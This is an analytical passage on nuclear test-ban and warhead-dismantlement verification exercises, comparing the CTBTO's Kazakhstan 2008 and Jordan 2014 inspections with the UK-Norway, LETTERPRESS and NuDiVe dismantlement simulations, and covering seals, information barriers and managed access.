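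The inspectors and the Arcanians went through several rounds of negotiation over measuring gamma radiation from the air. Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that the Arcanians eventually let the inspectors fly over the no-fly zone with radiation detectors, but without cameras or binoculars. At one point the two sides discussed putting blinds on all the windows. The surveys found some radioactive spots, most of which seemed to come from the old tests.

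On 12 September the team sent its progress report to Vienna. The inspectors had found no clear sign of a recent explosion, but they had noticed trucks and trailers near a borehole where nobody was building anything, a patch of scraped earth, and an orange trailer and tent with no obvious purpose. They had also seen a new-looking concrete platform, about four meters across, on top of another borehole. They could not tell whether these things were connected, and the seismic data did not point to a particular place. They named three priority areas but refused to rule out any of the rest, which frustrated the Arcanians.

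This was enough to extend the inspection, and the continuation period began on 14 September. The inspectors turned to the slower underground methods. They mapped the magnetic field by hand and with a sensor hanging from the helicopter. Radar showed them about the top five meters of soil. To look deeper, they passed electric currents through the ground, which worked down to about 100 meters, and used artificial electromagnetic fields for depths of 500 meters or more. These methods cover very little ground in a day, so the geophysicists depended on the other sub-teams to tell them where to start. Visual searches, radiation measurements and aftershock monitoring continued.

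The inspectors also tested air from the soil for argon-37, which nobody had done in a field experiment before. They drilled holes a meter deep, pumped the air into large plastic bags and took it back to a detector that China had developed.

### A quarrel about four square kilometers

Since the first day, the inspection team had wanted to enter an area that Arcania had closed, supposedly because of unexploded shells. On 15 September Walker announced that the clearance work was finished and the inspectors could enter. But he also declared a restricted site of two by two kilometers there for national security reasons. Outside the site, he limited the inspectors to certain routes and to a strip 500 meters wide along three of its sides.

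Wang accepted that Arcania could declare the site but not that it could decide where inspectors went outside it. Walker told him, "Take it or leave it!" Wang announced that his team would pack up and leave the next day. That evening he spoke by teleconference with the person playing the head of the organization in Vienna. He then went back to Walker and proposed flying over the restricted site to measure gamma radiation, and Walker accepted.

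This was probably the most instructive part of the exercise for managed access. Wang set aside the legal argument for the time being and got data about the place he cared about most, but only after a threat to abandon the inspection and a call to headquarters. In a real inspection, the evidence would fade during such a dispute.

On 21 September, near the end of the search, Walker invited Wang to see the orange trailer and tent but still kept him at a distance. When Wang asked for a soil sample, Walker collected it himself and handed it over.

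### What the control team had hidden

In the scenario, the tremor was an earthquake, not a nuclear explosion, but it happened while Arcania was preparing a nuclear test. The tent covered the borehole for the bomb, the trailer was for the instruments, and a trench for cables ran between them. The scenario designers had put about a dozen such clues in the area, some unrelated to each other, and the inspectors identified most of them.

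The team's mandate was to find out whether a nuclear explosion had taken place, and it correctly reported no evidence of one. The inspectors left without an explanation for the trailer, but this was not a failure, because the treaty does not ban preparations for a test. Its negotiators thought such a ban would be too hard to enforce.

A CTBTO brochure from April 2009 goes further and says that the inspection confirmed Arcania's claim of an earthquake. This seems too strong, because only people who had read the script could be certain that the event was an earthquake. Johnson reported after the first week that the network had not recorded any relevant aftershocks from an earthquake either. Wang himself said that his team presented facts and did not judge what the event had been.

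Wang called the scenario "very dubious". His inspectors had instructions to look for signs of an explosion, and the treaty's techniques are not designed to find preparations for one. He added that most states with nuclear weapons still maintain their test sites, where inspectors might see similar objects even if nobody was preparing a test. Walker answered that false leads were fair, because a real inspection might well have nothing to find and the team would still have to examine every suspicious feature and decide whether it mattered.

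Walker's argument does hold for a test of searching, and a team that only ever trained on guilty states would learn to expect guilt.

His argument is weaker as a defense of the whole exercise, because the inspectors never had to recognize a recent explosion. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting of the inspection manual, said the control team had found it harder than expected to write a scenario that was both credible and interesting.

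The radioactive evidence was the least realistic part. Arms Control Today reports that the Kazakh hosts did not allow soil sampling, although the CTBTO's brochure has a photograph of inspectors collecting soil. The hosts let inspectors take air samples but not analyze them. The inspectors practiced the procedures, and the control team made up the results, which were hard to reconcile with the real measurements. Wang said afterwards that his team would have found relevant radioactive substances if there had been any. He may be right, but the exercise could not confirm it because the laboratory results were invented.

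The geophysical methods had a better test, in which they detected changes in the ground from real nuclear explosions that had taken place more than 20 years earlier. Many of the old boreholes are still accessible, so this is better evidence about the instruments than about the inspectors' ability to find an unknown site. Drilling for samples would have cost several million dollars per hole.

### What the reviews found lacking

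The evaluation team included outside experts and CTBTO staff, who expected their observations to fill several hundred pages. Specialists then reviewed the results at a workshop on priorities for the coming years.

Some of the equipment was faulty. Modern generators with computer controls stalled on impurities in the Kazakh diesel and cut off the camp's electricity, while the sturdier local ones kept running. The electric toilets were also unreliable. The CTBTO had tested the housing in June at its Vienna headquarters (CTBTO (2008)), but without the steppe wind or Kazakh diesel. Walker told AP's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts* that one reason for going somewhere so remote was to see how logistical problems affected the inspectors' work.

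The workshop found larger gaps. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* lists radionuclide and noble gas sampling, visual observation, infrared imaging and active seismic surveys among the techniques that most needed development. The organizational priorities were health and safety, communications, data flow, a center to support operations and a facility to store and maintain equipment. The workshop also concluded that the CTBTO's inspection division lacked some of the experts it needed for this work, and suggested comparing each element's importance with its maturity and setting measurable milestones. The CTBTO drew up an action plan for 2009 to 2013.

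Several disputes in the field came from gaps in the procedures, and better inspectors could not have prevented them. By 2005 the draft inspection manual had reached 766 pages and the states still had not agreed on it, so they approved a 174-page test manual for the exercise. Participants still argued about whether the inspected state could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna, and they did not know what to do with data that inspectors had accidentally collected outside their mandate. According to a US cable on CTBTO talks in August 2009, the exercise also showed that the boundaries of the inspection area needed to be identified and marked more carefully.

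The CTBTO was developing a field information system to receive and sort everything inspectors collected, but the seismic sub-team's system processed its data separately. Experts at the 2009 talks worked through several cases and found that confidential data could enter the general system unless someone screened it first, which is a design fault. Walker's concern was that the system relied on forms at every step and would cause problems unless inspectors were thoroughly trained in it.

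Other weaknesses came more clearly from what people had not learned or practised. Some states had donated instruments just before the exercise, so inspectors had to use equipment they had not trained on. According to the cable, the people playing Arcania, the inspected state, did not know some of its main obligations under the treaty. The CTBTO wanted to list these obligations in the manual, but the players could also have learned them beforehand. The inspectors came from more than 20 countries and had never carried out a full inspection together.

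The team could not narrow down the search area in its first report, and the published accounts do not separate the possible causes. The inspectors may have misread the clues, but the clues also did not form a single pattern, and the team had lost days to the weather and was working to a shortened schedule.

The next training cycle was meant to increase the number of surrogate inspectors from 50 to 100. When CTBTO staff presented it in August 2009, the US delegation asked how the staff evaluated trainees, who were volunteers, and Brazil asked what qualified someone for visual observation. Almost none of the new nominees had experience with nuclear matters or on-site inspections.

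## Corrections after Kazakhstan and the Jordan exercise, 2009 to 2014

The CTBTO held its next integrated field exercise six years after the one in Kazakhstan. According to Sweeney, the action plan for 2009 to 2013 split the corrections into numbered sub-projects, including one on how to run exercises and another on a databank of information for planning an inspection. A second full exercise would then measure progress. The secretariat planned a series of build-up exercises before it, at the request of the signatory states' working group on verification.

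### Repairing the system

In Kazakhstan the Arcanian side had found broken seals and packing lists that did not match the equipment. By 2012 the CTBTO had a storage and maintenance facility, an equipment database called Hardcat and a written six-stage procedure for certifying instruments. Staff would maintain, calibrate, test and clean the instruments in quiet times, so that only paperwork and a signature remained when a request arrived. But in a rehearsal in April 2012 the database was not fully functioning, and staff had major problems producing an equipment list for the inspectors. They had corrected the list by September.

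The CTBTO also redesigned the base of operations. Its *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014) describes containers that fit into cargo aircraft and let inspectors use equipment, such as a generator, without unloading it.

Data handling had been another weak point in 2008. The CTBTO developed an integrated information system with separate areas for receiving data and working on it, so confidential material could in principle be screened out between the two. In April 2012, staff practiced with a single level of confidentiality because the CTBTO still had no overall confidentiality policy. The experts who reviewed that rehearsal said it was critical to test confidentiality more fully in the next integrated exercise.

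In 2009, the CTBTO held a tabletop exercise on the slower underground methods and published a technical report on it, *2009 Tabletop exercise (TTE09) in the use of continuation period techniques* (2010). It also field-tested cameras that record infrared and other light invisible to the eye, and planned to mount them on an aircraft.

Radioactive sampling needed the most work. In late 2012 the CTBTO could collect gas from the soil but had no system available to analyze it. The field laboratory needed repairs and could handle only a few samples a day. Derek Haas, an American radionuclide expert, described three ways to raise that number. Analysts could measure several samples at once, prepare each one faster at a higher risk of missing a weak signal, or ask the field teams for smaller samples.

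The people who played Arcania had not known some of their main duties under the treaty. At a review workshop in 2012, a CTBTO official described what an inspected state would have to prepare, including laws, logistical help and arrangements for protecting its secrets. Some of this would have to be ready in as little as six days. But Gordon MacLeod, who managed the preparations, acknowledged that the planners had always concentrated on getting equipment and support ready for the inspectors. They had not done the same for the inspected state's team or the control team.

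One shortage ended when the United States gave up its boycott of the inspection work. By 2014 it was contributing fully and sending experts from its national laboratories, according to Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*.

### Training the surrogate inspectors

Signatory states nominated the candidates for the CTBTO's second training cycle. The cycle included an advanced course, and trainees belonged to sub-teams for particular techniques, such as visual observation or the underground methods used in the continuation period. Those who took part in the smaller exercises received further training beforehand.

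Even the planned pool of 100 surrogate inspectors would not guarantee a team of 40. At the 2012 workshop, the visual observation group warned that many of its members from the second cycle might be unavailable for the next full exercise, so newcomers would need training. CTBTO staff also wanted to update the roster of inspectors constantly, add the details needed for visas and settle contracts in advance, because they would have only days to get people across a border.

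The workshop, held about two years before the Jordan exercise, also reviewed what each sub-team could do. The visual observers were ready for conventional searching but not yet ready to use the new cameras. The seismic sub-team handled its sensors well but needed practice in analyzing the data, and one of its servers was broken. The geophysicists thought they were ready to use the shallow methods, although the CTBTO had not finished the written procedures. Everyone needed more training in combining results and deciding what to do next.

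Training was hard to organize because much of the equipment was late. Some surrogate inspectors would not see certain instruments until the 2013 exercise, so Luis Gaya-Piqué, who presented the exercise plans, suggested using it partly for on-the-job training. This made sense for the trainees but made the exercise a weaker test. If an inspector misreads an infrared image from a camera that arrived the same week, evaluators learn little about the inspector's training course.

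A CTBTO training specialist named Milic proposed defining the jobs on the team first and then choosing people to fit them, instead of picking good participants and building the team around them. Her program covered knowledge of the inspection documents, technical skill with equipment, teamwork, and non-technical skills. It was also meant to teach inspectors to assemble small details into a bigger picture. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) reports that training workshops continued until at least November 2013, when the CTBTO held one in Yangzhou, China.

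### Three build-up exercises with four numbers

Accounts differ on how many build-up exercises there were. The CTBTO numbered them by the phase of the inspection they covered: I for the launch, II for entry into the inspected state, III for the search and IV for the departure. It ran II and IV together, so the four numbered exercises took place as three events. John Walker, who led the evaluation in Jordan, accordingly counted three, while the CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2014 (IFE14)* includes a photograph from "Build-up Exercise IV". Kimball uses the term more loosely for a series of tests that began in 2009 and took place in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan.

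For the launch exercise in April 2012, the staff in Vienna opened an operations support center and worked through the tasks that follow a request for an inspection. Most of the exercise took place at desks, but participants also selected and packed some equipment. A core team of CTBTO staff started on the inspection plan at once, since experts on call would need time to arrive. Some of the core team would later go into the field, so they would not have to explain the whole plan to strangers.

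The teams generally met their deadlines, but the division of work caused trouble. Several teams shared responsibility for logistics, and reviewers saw a risk that urgent jobs would go undone because each team assumed another was handling them. The planning team and the core team also overlapped, and the reviewers disagreed about whether to merge them. One expert said that the radionuclide specialists lacked the tools to interpret data from the monitoring network, which they would need before leaving Vienna.

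The September exercise was much larger. With help from the Austrian military, more than 90 people moved 65 tonnes of equipment and put up 17 tents over seven working days. They rehearsed the arrival, the equipment check, the negotiations and an ambush by journalists. Malcolm Coxhead, the manual's lead drafter, played the chief representative of the inspected state. When inspectors made friendly remarks about his side's cooperation, he used them for political advantage. The two sides later argued over how to describe that cooperation in the findings.

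The departure phase received only five or six hours. The inspectors had taken no measurements, so they could practice the format of a findings document but had no data to put in it. Nobody served as health and safety officer, although specialists had made health and safety a priority in 2009.

Participants disagreed about how obstructive the inspected state should be in future exercises. Some thought a very obstructive opponent would help inspectors build important skills. Others wanted to wait until the CTBTO had reached a basic level of readiness, because a determined host could halt the whole exercise. Both arguments have merit, but the second concerns the exercise's value as practice. An exercise meant to test whether inspectors can cope with a hostile government will reveal little if the host cooperates.

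The search exercise was planned for 26 May to 7 June 2013 at Ujmajor, a military site in Hungary, with 12 days of inspection activities. The planners wanted the inspectors to choose equipment for the needs of the search, not for demonstration, so the scenario was meant to let them use both the initial and the slower methods from the first day. The CTBTO called this "inspection team functionality", meaning that the team decides its next steps each day from the data it has. Gas sampling would still not include analysis. The planners expected to have about 18 months afterwards to apply what they learned.

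### Inventing a nuclear test in Jordan

MacLeod told an interviewer that the planners first asked how a real nuclear test would appear to the CTBTO's monitoring network, then worked backward to the conditions on the ground. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos led the task force that took on this work in November 2012. Its senior experts came from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, and several had worked on nuclear testing for many years. They studied 150 possible locations on maps and aerial photographs.

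Jordan has never had a nuclear test, so it had no old craters and boreholes like those the inspectors had seen in Kazakhstan, and the task force had to supply nearly all the evidence itself. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) describes how it modeled the tremor that triggered the inspection and buried borehole casings and pipes for the geophysicists to detect. The inspectors could also look from the air for freshly exposed ground and imported material. According to Mackby, who attended as a technical observer, the scenario's designers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive noble gases to some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analyzed them. Only the control team knew the scenario.

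In the story, the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 tremor in the state of Maridia at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October 2014. It then detected xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce but that also escapes from some civil plants. Maridia's neighbor Alluvia detected the gas at its own station and requested an inspection. Maridia said that the tremor was an earthquake in a region where three tectonic plates meet, and that the xenon came from a plant to the southwest that made medical isotopes.

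The exercise began on 3 November, when the Executive Council approved the inspection, and ended on 9 December. The CTBTO says the preparation had taken four years. The inspection area was close to the treaty's maximum of 1,000 square kilometers, but the inspection lasted only about 30 of a possible 130 days, and the planners compressed the 25-day initial period into ten days.

Mackby writes that 150 tonnes of equipment, including 431 separately listed pieces, left for Maridia within the six days the treaty allows, but this was probably true only in the scenario. Participants in the 2012 workshop expected to ship the equipment, select the inspectors and arrange the visas ahead of time, and MacLeod said then that the exercise would not play out the full launch phase.

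The cost is also uncertain. Kimball gives an estimate of $10.3 million, including contributions in kind from nine states and the European Union. Mackby, writing afterwards, reports that the secretariat spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money and in kind. The figure for Kazakhstan excludes such contributions, so it is comparable only with the secretariat's own spending.

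### From 1,000 square kilometers to a quarry

The 40 inspectors set up their base in a parking lot overlooking the Dead Sea. They slept in a nearby hotel, so the exercise did not repeat the test of living in a remote camp. But they worked 12 to 14 hours a day in terrain that rises from more than 400 meters below sea level to over 1,800 meters above it. Rodents gnawed through cables almost daily, and they lost some data as a result. They also had to bargain with Bedouin herders and landowners for permission to install instruments. Mackby counts more than 200 experts from 44 countries in the whole exercise, while Labak and colleagues count over 250 from about 50 countries and mention activities in Austria at the same time.

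Before going into the field, the inspectors studied satellite images and archives. From 11 November they flew over the whole area in helicopters with handheld cameras, drove through it looking for anything unusual, measured radiation and set up 18 seismic stations. They placed the stations based on the tremor's estimated location, hoping to detect aftershocks and the collapse of an underground cavity.

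The seismic system used small arrays, each about 100 meters across with four sensors. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) gives the target as magnitude −2, at which the ground moves about a million times less than in a magnitude 4 event at the same distance. The seismologists had tested and improved every part of the system in Austria and Hungary, but Jordan's steep slopes still caused considerable problems that they had not expected from the build-up exercises.

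Observers on the ground and in the air looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. They drew a boundary, called a polygon, on the map around each suspicious place. By 20 November the inspectors had marked 29 polygons and carried out 137 field missions, 35 of them for visual observation on the ground.

The team then had to decide which polygons to examine with the slow methods. Four or five groups went out each day, everyone met in the morning and evening to discuss the results, and the leaders planned missions two days ahead. MacLeod, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) write that the team tried to base each decision on facts and data as far as possible. The inspectors flew over the area again, received updated information from Vienna about where the tremor had occurred, and visited more sites on the ground. They then dropped most of the polygons in the south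 or moved them down the list, while polygons 18 and 29 stayed at the top.

In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in a hillside. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. They asked Maridia for permission to sample the air behind the door. They then drew the air out through a tube and compressed it into a tank for the laboratory.

Then an inspector on the hill above, who was wiping a pipe to test for traces of radioactivity, touched its cap and it came off in his hand. The Maridian representative protested that inspectors must ask before they handle anything, demanded an explanation and threatened to bar them from the site. The hinge was broken, as the inspector explained, but the timing was bad because his team was about to ask for permission to bring in heavy drilling machines.

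Polygon 29 was an old quarry. When Maridia noticed the inspectors' interest, it quickly declared a restricted site there for security reasons. The inspectors still saw a pipe with wires coming out of the ground, cracked buildings and freshly plowed land. Satellite photographs showed that someone had improved the road since September. None of these signs proves an explosion, and an earthquake can also crack a building, but together they gave the team a reason to spend its scarce time there.

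Maridia's behavior also affected the plan. The inspection team leader, Gregor Malich, told his colleagues that Maridia seemed to want them out of the area soon, so it would be worth starting on the continuation-period methods. In the progress report of 22 November, the inspectors noted "a discrepancy" between Maridia's explanation and their findings. They had recorded four local seismic events and identified one of them as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock.

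One group went back to the hill in polygon 18 to look for a tunnel by measuring small changes in gravity. They marked out a grid with stakes, tape and paint and took readings square by square. At the quarry, Maridia delayed the drilling machines for a few days. The machines could make holes about five meters deep, and inspectors put tubes into the holes and drew air overnight into a large balloon. They also compressed this air and took it to the base, which had the world's only portable laboratory for analyzing argon.

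By 2 December the laboratory had found xenon in several soil gas samples from polygon 29. In all, it detected two forms of xenon and argon-37. The delay would have mattered in a real inspection because xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days, so only about one percent would have remained 35 days after the supposed explosion. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so half of it would have remained.

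Maridia still denied everything when the two sides signed the preliminary findings on 6 December. The inspectors had also found iodine-131 at the quarry, which Maridia blamed on a spill from a groundwater study. A high level of argon-37 was not conclusive on its own either, because the gas forms from calcium, which is abundant in limestone. The xenon was harder to explain away. Charles Carrigan, who played a Maridian official, works at the American laboratory that developed the soil gas sampling system, so he understood the evidence very well.

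### How well the inspection went

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". He also claimed that the organization had mastered every component of verification, and that inspections had reached the same level as the monitoring network. His head of inspections, Oleg Rozhkov, had predicted before the results were available that the exercise would prove that inspections were a viable deterrent.

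Walker's preliminary judgment was more careful. He said the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and clearly better than Kazakhstan and the three build-up exercises. He had experience on both sides, having led the Arcanian delegation in 2008, but this also means he was not an outsider.

The CTBTO's stated objectives for the exercise were broad, covering all phases of an inspection, 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques, and new elements such as the support center and the transport system, all to be tested together. An inspection team could go through every phase and use every listed technique without searching particularly well. Before Jordan, Walker and a CTBTO official had outlined a more demanding evaluation, with questions about progress, current readiness, and remaining gaps and training needs. Walker had also pointed out that evaluators would first have to define words such as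 "timely" and "effective".

Some experts viewed the exercise very positively overall but gave Mackby some initial criticisms of the inspectors. They said that some inspectors had missed obvious signs, and that the team had underestimated travel times and had not studied its data well enough in advance to rule out places where a nuclear test would have been impossible. The team also took longer than expected to find the iodine-131 and should have collected more samples. These are faults of judgment and planning, which the earlier courses were meant to improve.

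Equipment failed too, including a high-resolution camera on an early flight and some radiation detectors. The experts thought staff should have run the instruments more often while they were in storage. This suggests the certification procedure had solved the paperwork problem of 2008 better than the technical one. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped create the scenario, saw "dramatic progress" since Kazakhstan but wanted the team to upload and process information faster.

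The table compares the two exercises. The duration of the first comes from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2008* (2009), and the number of techniques from Mackby.

| | Kazakhstan (IFE08) | Jordan (IFE14) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four weeks | Five weeks |
| Inspection area | 1,000 square kilometers on a former nuclear test site | About 1,000 square kilometers with no history of testing |
| Inspectors in the field | Up to 40 | 40 |
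| People playing the inspected state | 5 | About 25 |
| Techniques used, out of 17 | 10 | 15 |
| Equipment | About 50 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Event in the scenario | An earthquake during preparations for a nuclear test | An apparent underground nuclear explosion |
| Radioactive evidence | Invented laboratory results | Real measurements of samples, some with added gas |
| CTBTO's spending without gifts | About $6 million | About $10 million |
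| Result | No evidence of an explosion; no single suspicious place | Strong evidence of an explosion at one quarry |

The biggest improvement was in the scenario. Jordan's scenario, unlike Kazakhstan's, included an explosion for the inspectors to recognize. They had to rule out most of the area and find the right quarry, and they did. But the difference in results doesn't measure how much the inspectors had improved, because the Jordan team had an easier question to answer, with clues that led to the quarry.

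The control team also intervened to keep the inspection within the scenario. On 24 November Hawkins said that the inspectors were more or less where they should be. The published accounts do not show how much of that was due to the inspectors themselves.

The noble gas results need similar care. The designers added gas to the samples after the inspectors had taken them, so the laboratory had something real to measure, a clear improvement on 2008. But this was a weaker test of the borehole crew, because the laboratory would presumably have found the added xenon even if the crew had let ordinary air leak into the tube.

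### What Jordan left untested

Zerbo's claim that nobody could hide an explosion depends on gas reaching the surface. CTBTO (2011) estimated that inspectors might detect noble gases near the site for as long as four to six months after an underground test, but only if the gas vents or seeps out. Mackby notes that a fully contained explosion might release none, though this would be unusual. Inspectors would then have to rely on other signs or drill for radioactive samples. The exercise left out two techniques, drilling and resonance seismometry, which uses seismic waves to look for underground cavities.

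The compressed schedule also left some doubts. Carrigan complained that there were many techniques and little time to use them. The laboratory analyzed only three to five samples a day, so the bottleneck Haas had described in 2012 remained. A team with 130 days could have collected more evidence, but it would also have had to rotate inspectors, keep equipment working and put up with an uncooperative host for much longer.

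The formal review began in April 2015 with a workshop of about 100 experts from 30 countries in Ramat-Gan, Israel, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection workshop in Israel to evaluate IFE14* (2015). A second workshop was due in Vienna in June. The CTBTO planned to combine the results with the external evaluators' observations in a new action plan by the end of the year.

The overall assessments in later conference papers came from people who knew the Jordan exercise best but were judging their own work. Hermann Lampalzer, who had run the launch exercise for the CTBTO, called Jordan an important milestone in *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise* (2015). MacLeod and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the Jordan exercise had successfully demonstrated the state of the inspection system.

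Some of the old problems were still being raised ten years later. In a paper for a 2025 CTBTO fellowship, four young researchers compared the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan and made recommendations for Namibia. The recommendations included better logistics and better integration of data, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

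## Practicing inspections at sites that hold secrets

A plant that takes nuclear warheads apart could not let inspectors search as freely as they did in Jordan, because most of what is inside it is secret. (AI data centers would have a milder version of this problem, because they hold trade secrets.) The host also has a legal reason to refuse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids those states to acquire them. If an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons learned how a warhead was built, both sides could be in breach.

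No treaty yet sends inspectors to watch a warhead's dismantlement, but several governments have rehearsed it.

### Britain and Norway change places

In 2007, experts from four Norwegian laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) began working on how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify dismantlement. The two governments reported their first results in *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) and said no nuclear-armed state had tried such research with a non-nuclear one before.

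The exercise used an invented treaty between two fictional countries. The Kingdom of Torland planned to dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs and invited the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantlement of one. In December 2008, Luvania's inspectors went to Norway to get to know the buildings in a mock-up of Torland's weapons laboratory. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days.

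Norway played nuclear-armed Torland and Britain played Luvania. The planners swapped the roles partly as a precaution, since Norwegian hosts had no real warhead designs to reveal. The swap also made each side see the problem from the other's position. Also as a precaution, the core of the "bomb" was cobalt-60, a radioactive material used in industry and medicine, instead of plutonium.

### Following one bomb through the plant

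Luvania wanted to confirm that the object was what Torland said it was, and that nobody removed the core along the way. Its inspectors asked for building plans, serial numbers, measurements of the weapon and photographs of themselves at work inside. Both teams thought the first visit had settled most of this, but many details were still unsettled when they met again. Torland conceded points that affected neither security nor proliferation, then became firmer as the requests went beyond what the two sides had agreed. Torland's negotiating position was slightly weaker because it had invited the inspection, but the Luvanians gradually realized that other countries would judge their conduct too.

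Torland let a few inspectors see the bomb's outer casing, but not look inside, and gave them some redacted papers with serial numbers and dates. Before entering the high-security area, the inspectors showed identification, handed over phones and watches, and went through a metal detector. Escorts kept them out of marked zones, and covers hid sensitive equipment. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, and Torland read their notes before releasing them. Torland's staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors supervised.

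The inspectors couldn't look inside the container, so they used an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only whether it meets an agreed condition. The device recorded gamma radiation from the closed container and compared it with the declared material. It showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was absent or insufficient, then deleted the data. Inspectors can't check a green light against anything else, so both sides have to trust the device. Britain and Norway therefore designed it together and made its parts easy to swap, so inspectors could have components replaced before use and take the originals away to examine.

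The light showed what was in a container only at the moment of the check. To cover the time between checks, the inspectors needed a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing where the item had been and that nobody had tampered with it. They first had the empty dismantlement room swept for radiation, and they sealed possible ways out. They then monitored every person and object going in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the bomb or its parts.

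The host supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors added glitter glue, which sets in a random pattern. They photographed each seal and later switched between old and new photographs on a screen to spot any change. After each stage of the dismantlement, the information barrier checked the container said to hold the core, and ordinary detectors confirmed that the other containers held nothing radioactive. Torland finally moved the core to a monitored store.

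The light was green all four times. Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, but it could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. A fake containing the right radioactive material might have produced the same lights. The two governments call this the "initialisation problem". It is serious because, if the original object is a fake, even a perfect chain of custody proves only that nobody switched it.

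The chain had weak points too. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Covered tools could have concealed material. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors also thought they should have studied the area before rushing in.

### A host that puts security first

The Norwegian buildings were not high-security sites, so the players could only lightly simulate the security. In December 2010 the exercise moved to a low-security part of an AWE site, with Britain now playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania. According to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), the Norwegian team had experience of chemical weapons inspections, national safeguards or playing the host in the earlier exercises. The planners described the new Torland as inexperienced with inspections,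 preoccupied with security and unlikely to volunteer anything.

The teams spent the first day negotiating a visit to the building where the bomb would arrive.

| Luvania's request | Torland's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building plans and a GPS reading | No, because the layout is part of the site's security | A visit along prescribed walkways |
| Full access to relevant areas | Four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes | Two visits, so that everyone could go |
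| A trial of seals on the container | Only with equipment that Torland supplies and operates | Luvania takes a random sample away for testing and checks the seals once they are on |
| Details of the container's construction | No, because the container helps protect the bomb | None |
| Background radiation readings | They might reveal what happens in the building | A topic for later technical talks |

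On the second day, the teams discovered that they had meant different things by "facility". The inspectors thought their 75 minutes applied only to the room with the container, but the hosts counted time anywhere in the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the time.

The compromise on seals nearly worked. Luvania picked two sets at random and kept one for testing. A host carried the other in a clear plastic bag, which the inspectors were supposed to keep in view. Both sides lost sight of the bag at some point before the seals went on, even though the trip was short and everyone involved knew why watching it mattered.

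*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors left knowing too little about the building to identify routes by which someone might divert material. They also knew too little about the container or the room to judge whether Torland could fake a radiation measurement. Managed access had protected the secrets, but the inspectors could not plan a proper inspection.

The two governments concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and raises confidence. That is plausible, but the planners changed the site, the host country and the host's instructions at once, so the comparison can't show which change hindered the inspection most.

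The effect of the role reversal is also hard to judge. The British participants found that the Norwegians challenged long-standing opinions, which is a good reason to mix the teams. But the swap also made the test less realistic. Norwegian hosts protecting an imaginary weapon had less to fear from a mistake than staff at a real weapons plant would, and British inspectors with access to AWE's expertise probably knew more about such plants than inspectors from a non-nuclear state like Luvania would.

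### LETTERPRESS and the first exercise at Jülich

Britain and the United States had been working together on monitoring methods since 2000, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). In 2010 and 2011 they ran their own dismantlement exercise between two fictional nuclear-armed countries, Tachonia and Avalonia. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, explain that the players negotiated which equipment to use, and then a detailed protocol for using it, before they carried out the visit.

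The two countries later joined Norway and Sweden in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Its first project was LETTERPRESS, a role-playing inspection in the field, according to *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019). The partners held it in 2017 at Royal Air Force Honington in England, a former weapons base (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017)). They then divided the follow-up work between verification strategies and technologies, and Hiroshima for Peace reports that another exercise was possible within the treaty review cycle ending in 2025.

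A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), had 25 member countries by 2022, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. As part of IPNDV's work, France and Germany organized the Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise (NuDiVe) at the German research center in Jülich in September 2019. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part (Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*). The exercise focused on procedures, which the organizers had scripted in detail, including each interaction between a host and an inspector. The evaluators found this too rigid and recommended more flexibility.

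### How the chain broke in 2022

France and Germany repeated the exercise at Jülich from 4 to 8 April 2022, with players from 11 countries. In the scenario, the state of Ipindovia had to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500, and inspectors had already verified several dismantlements. A radioactive source imitated roughly 50 grams of plutonium. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* says that the organizers put returning players on a different team than in 2019. The teams stayed in separate hotels and ate at separate tables.

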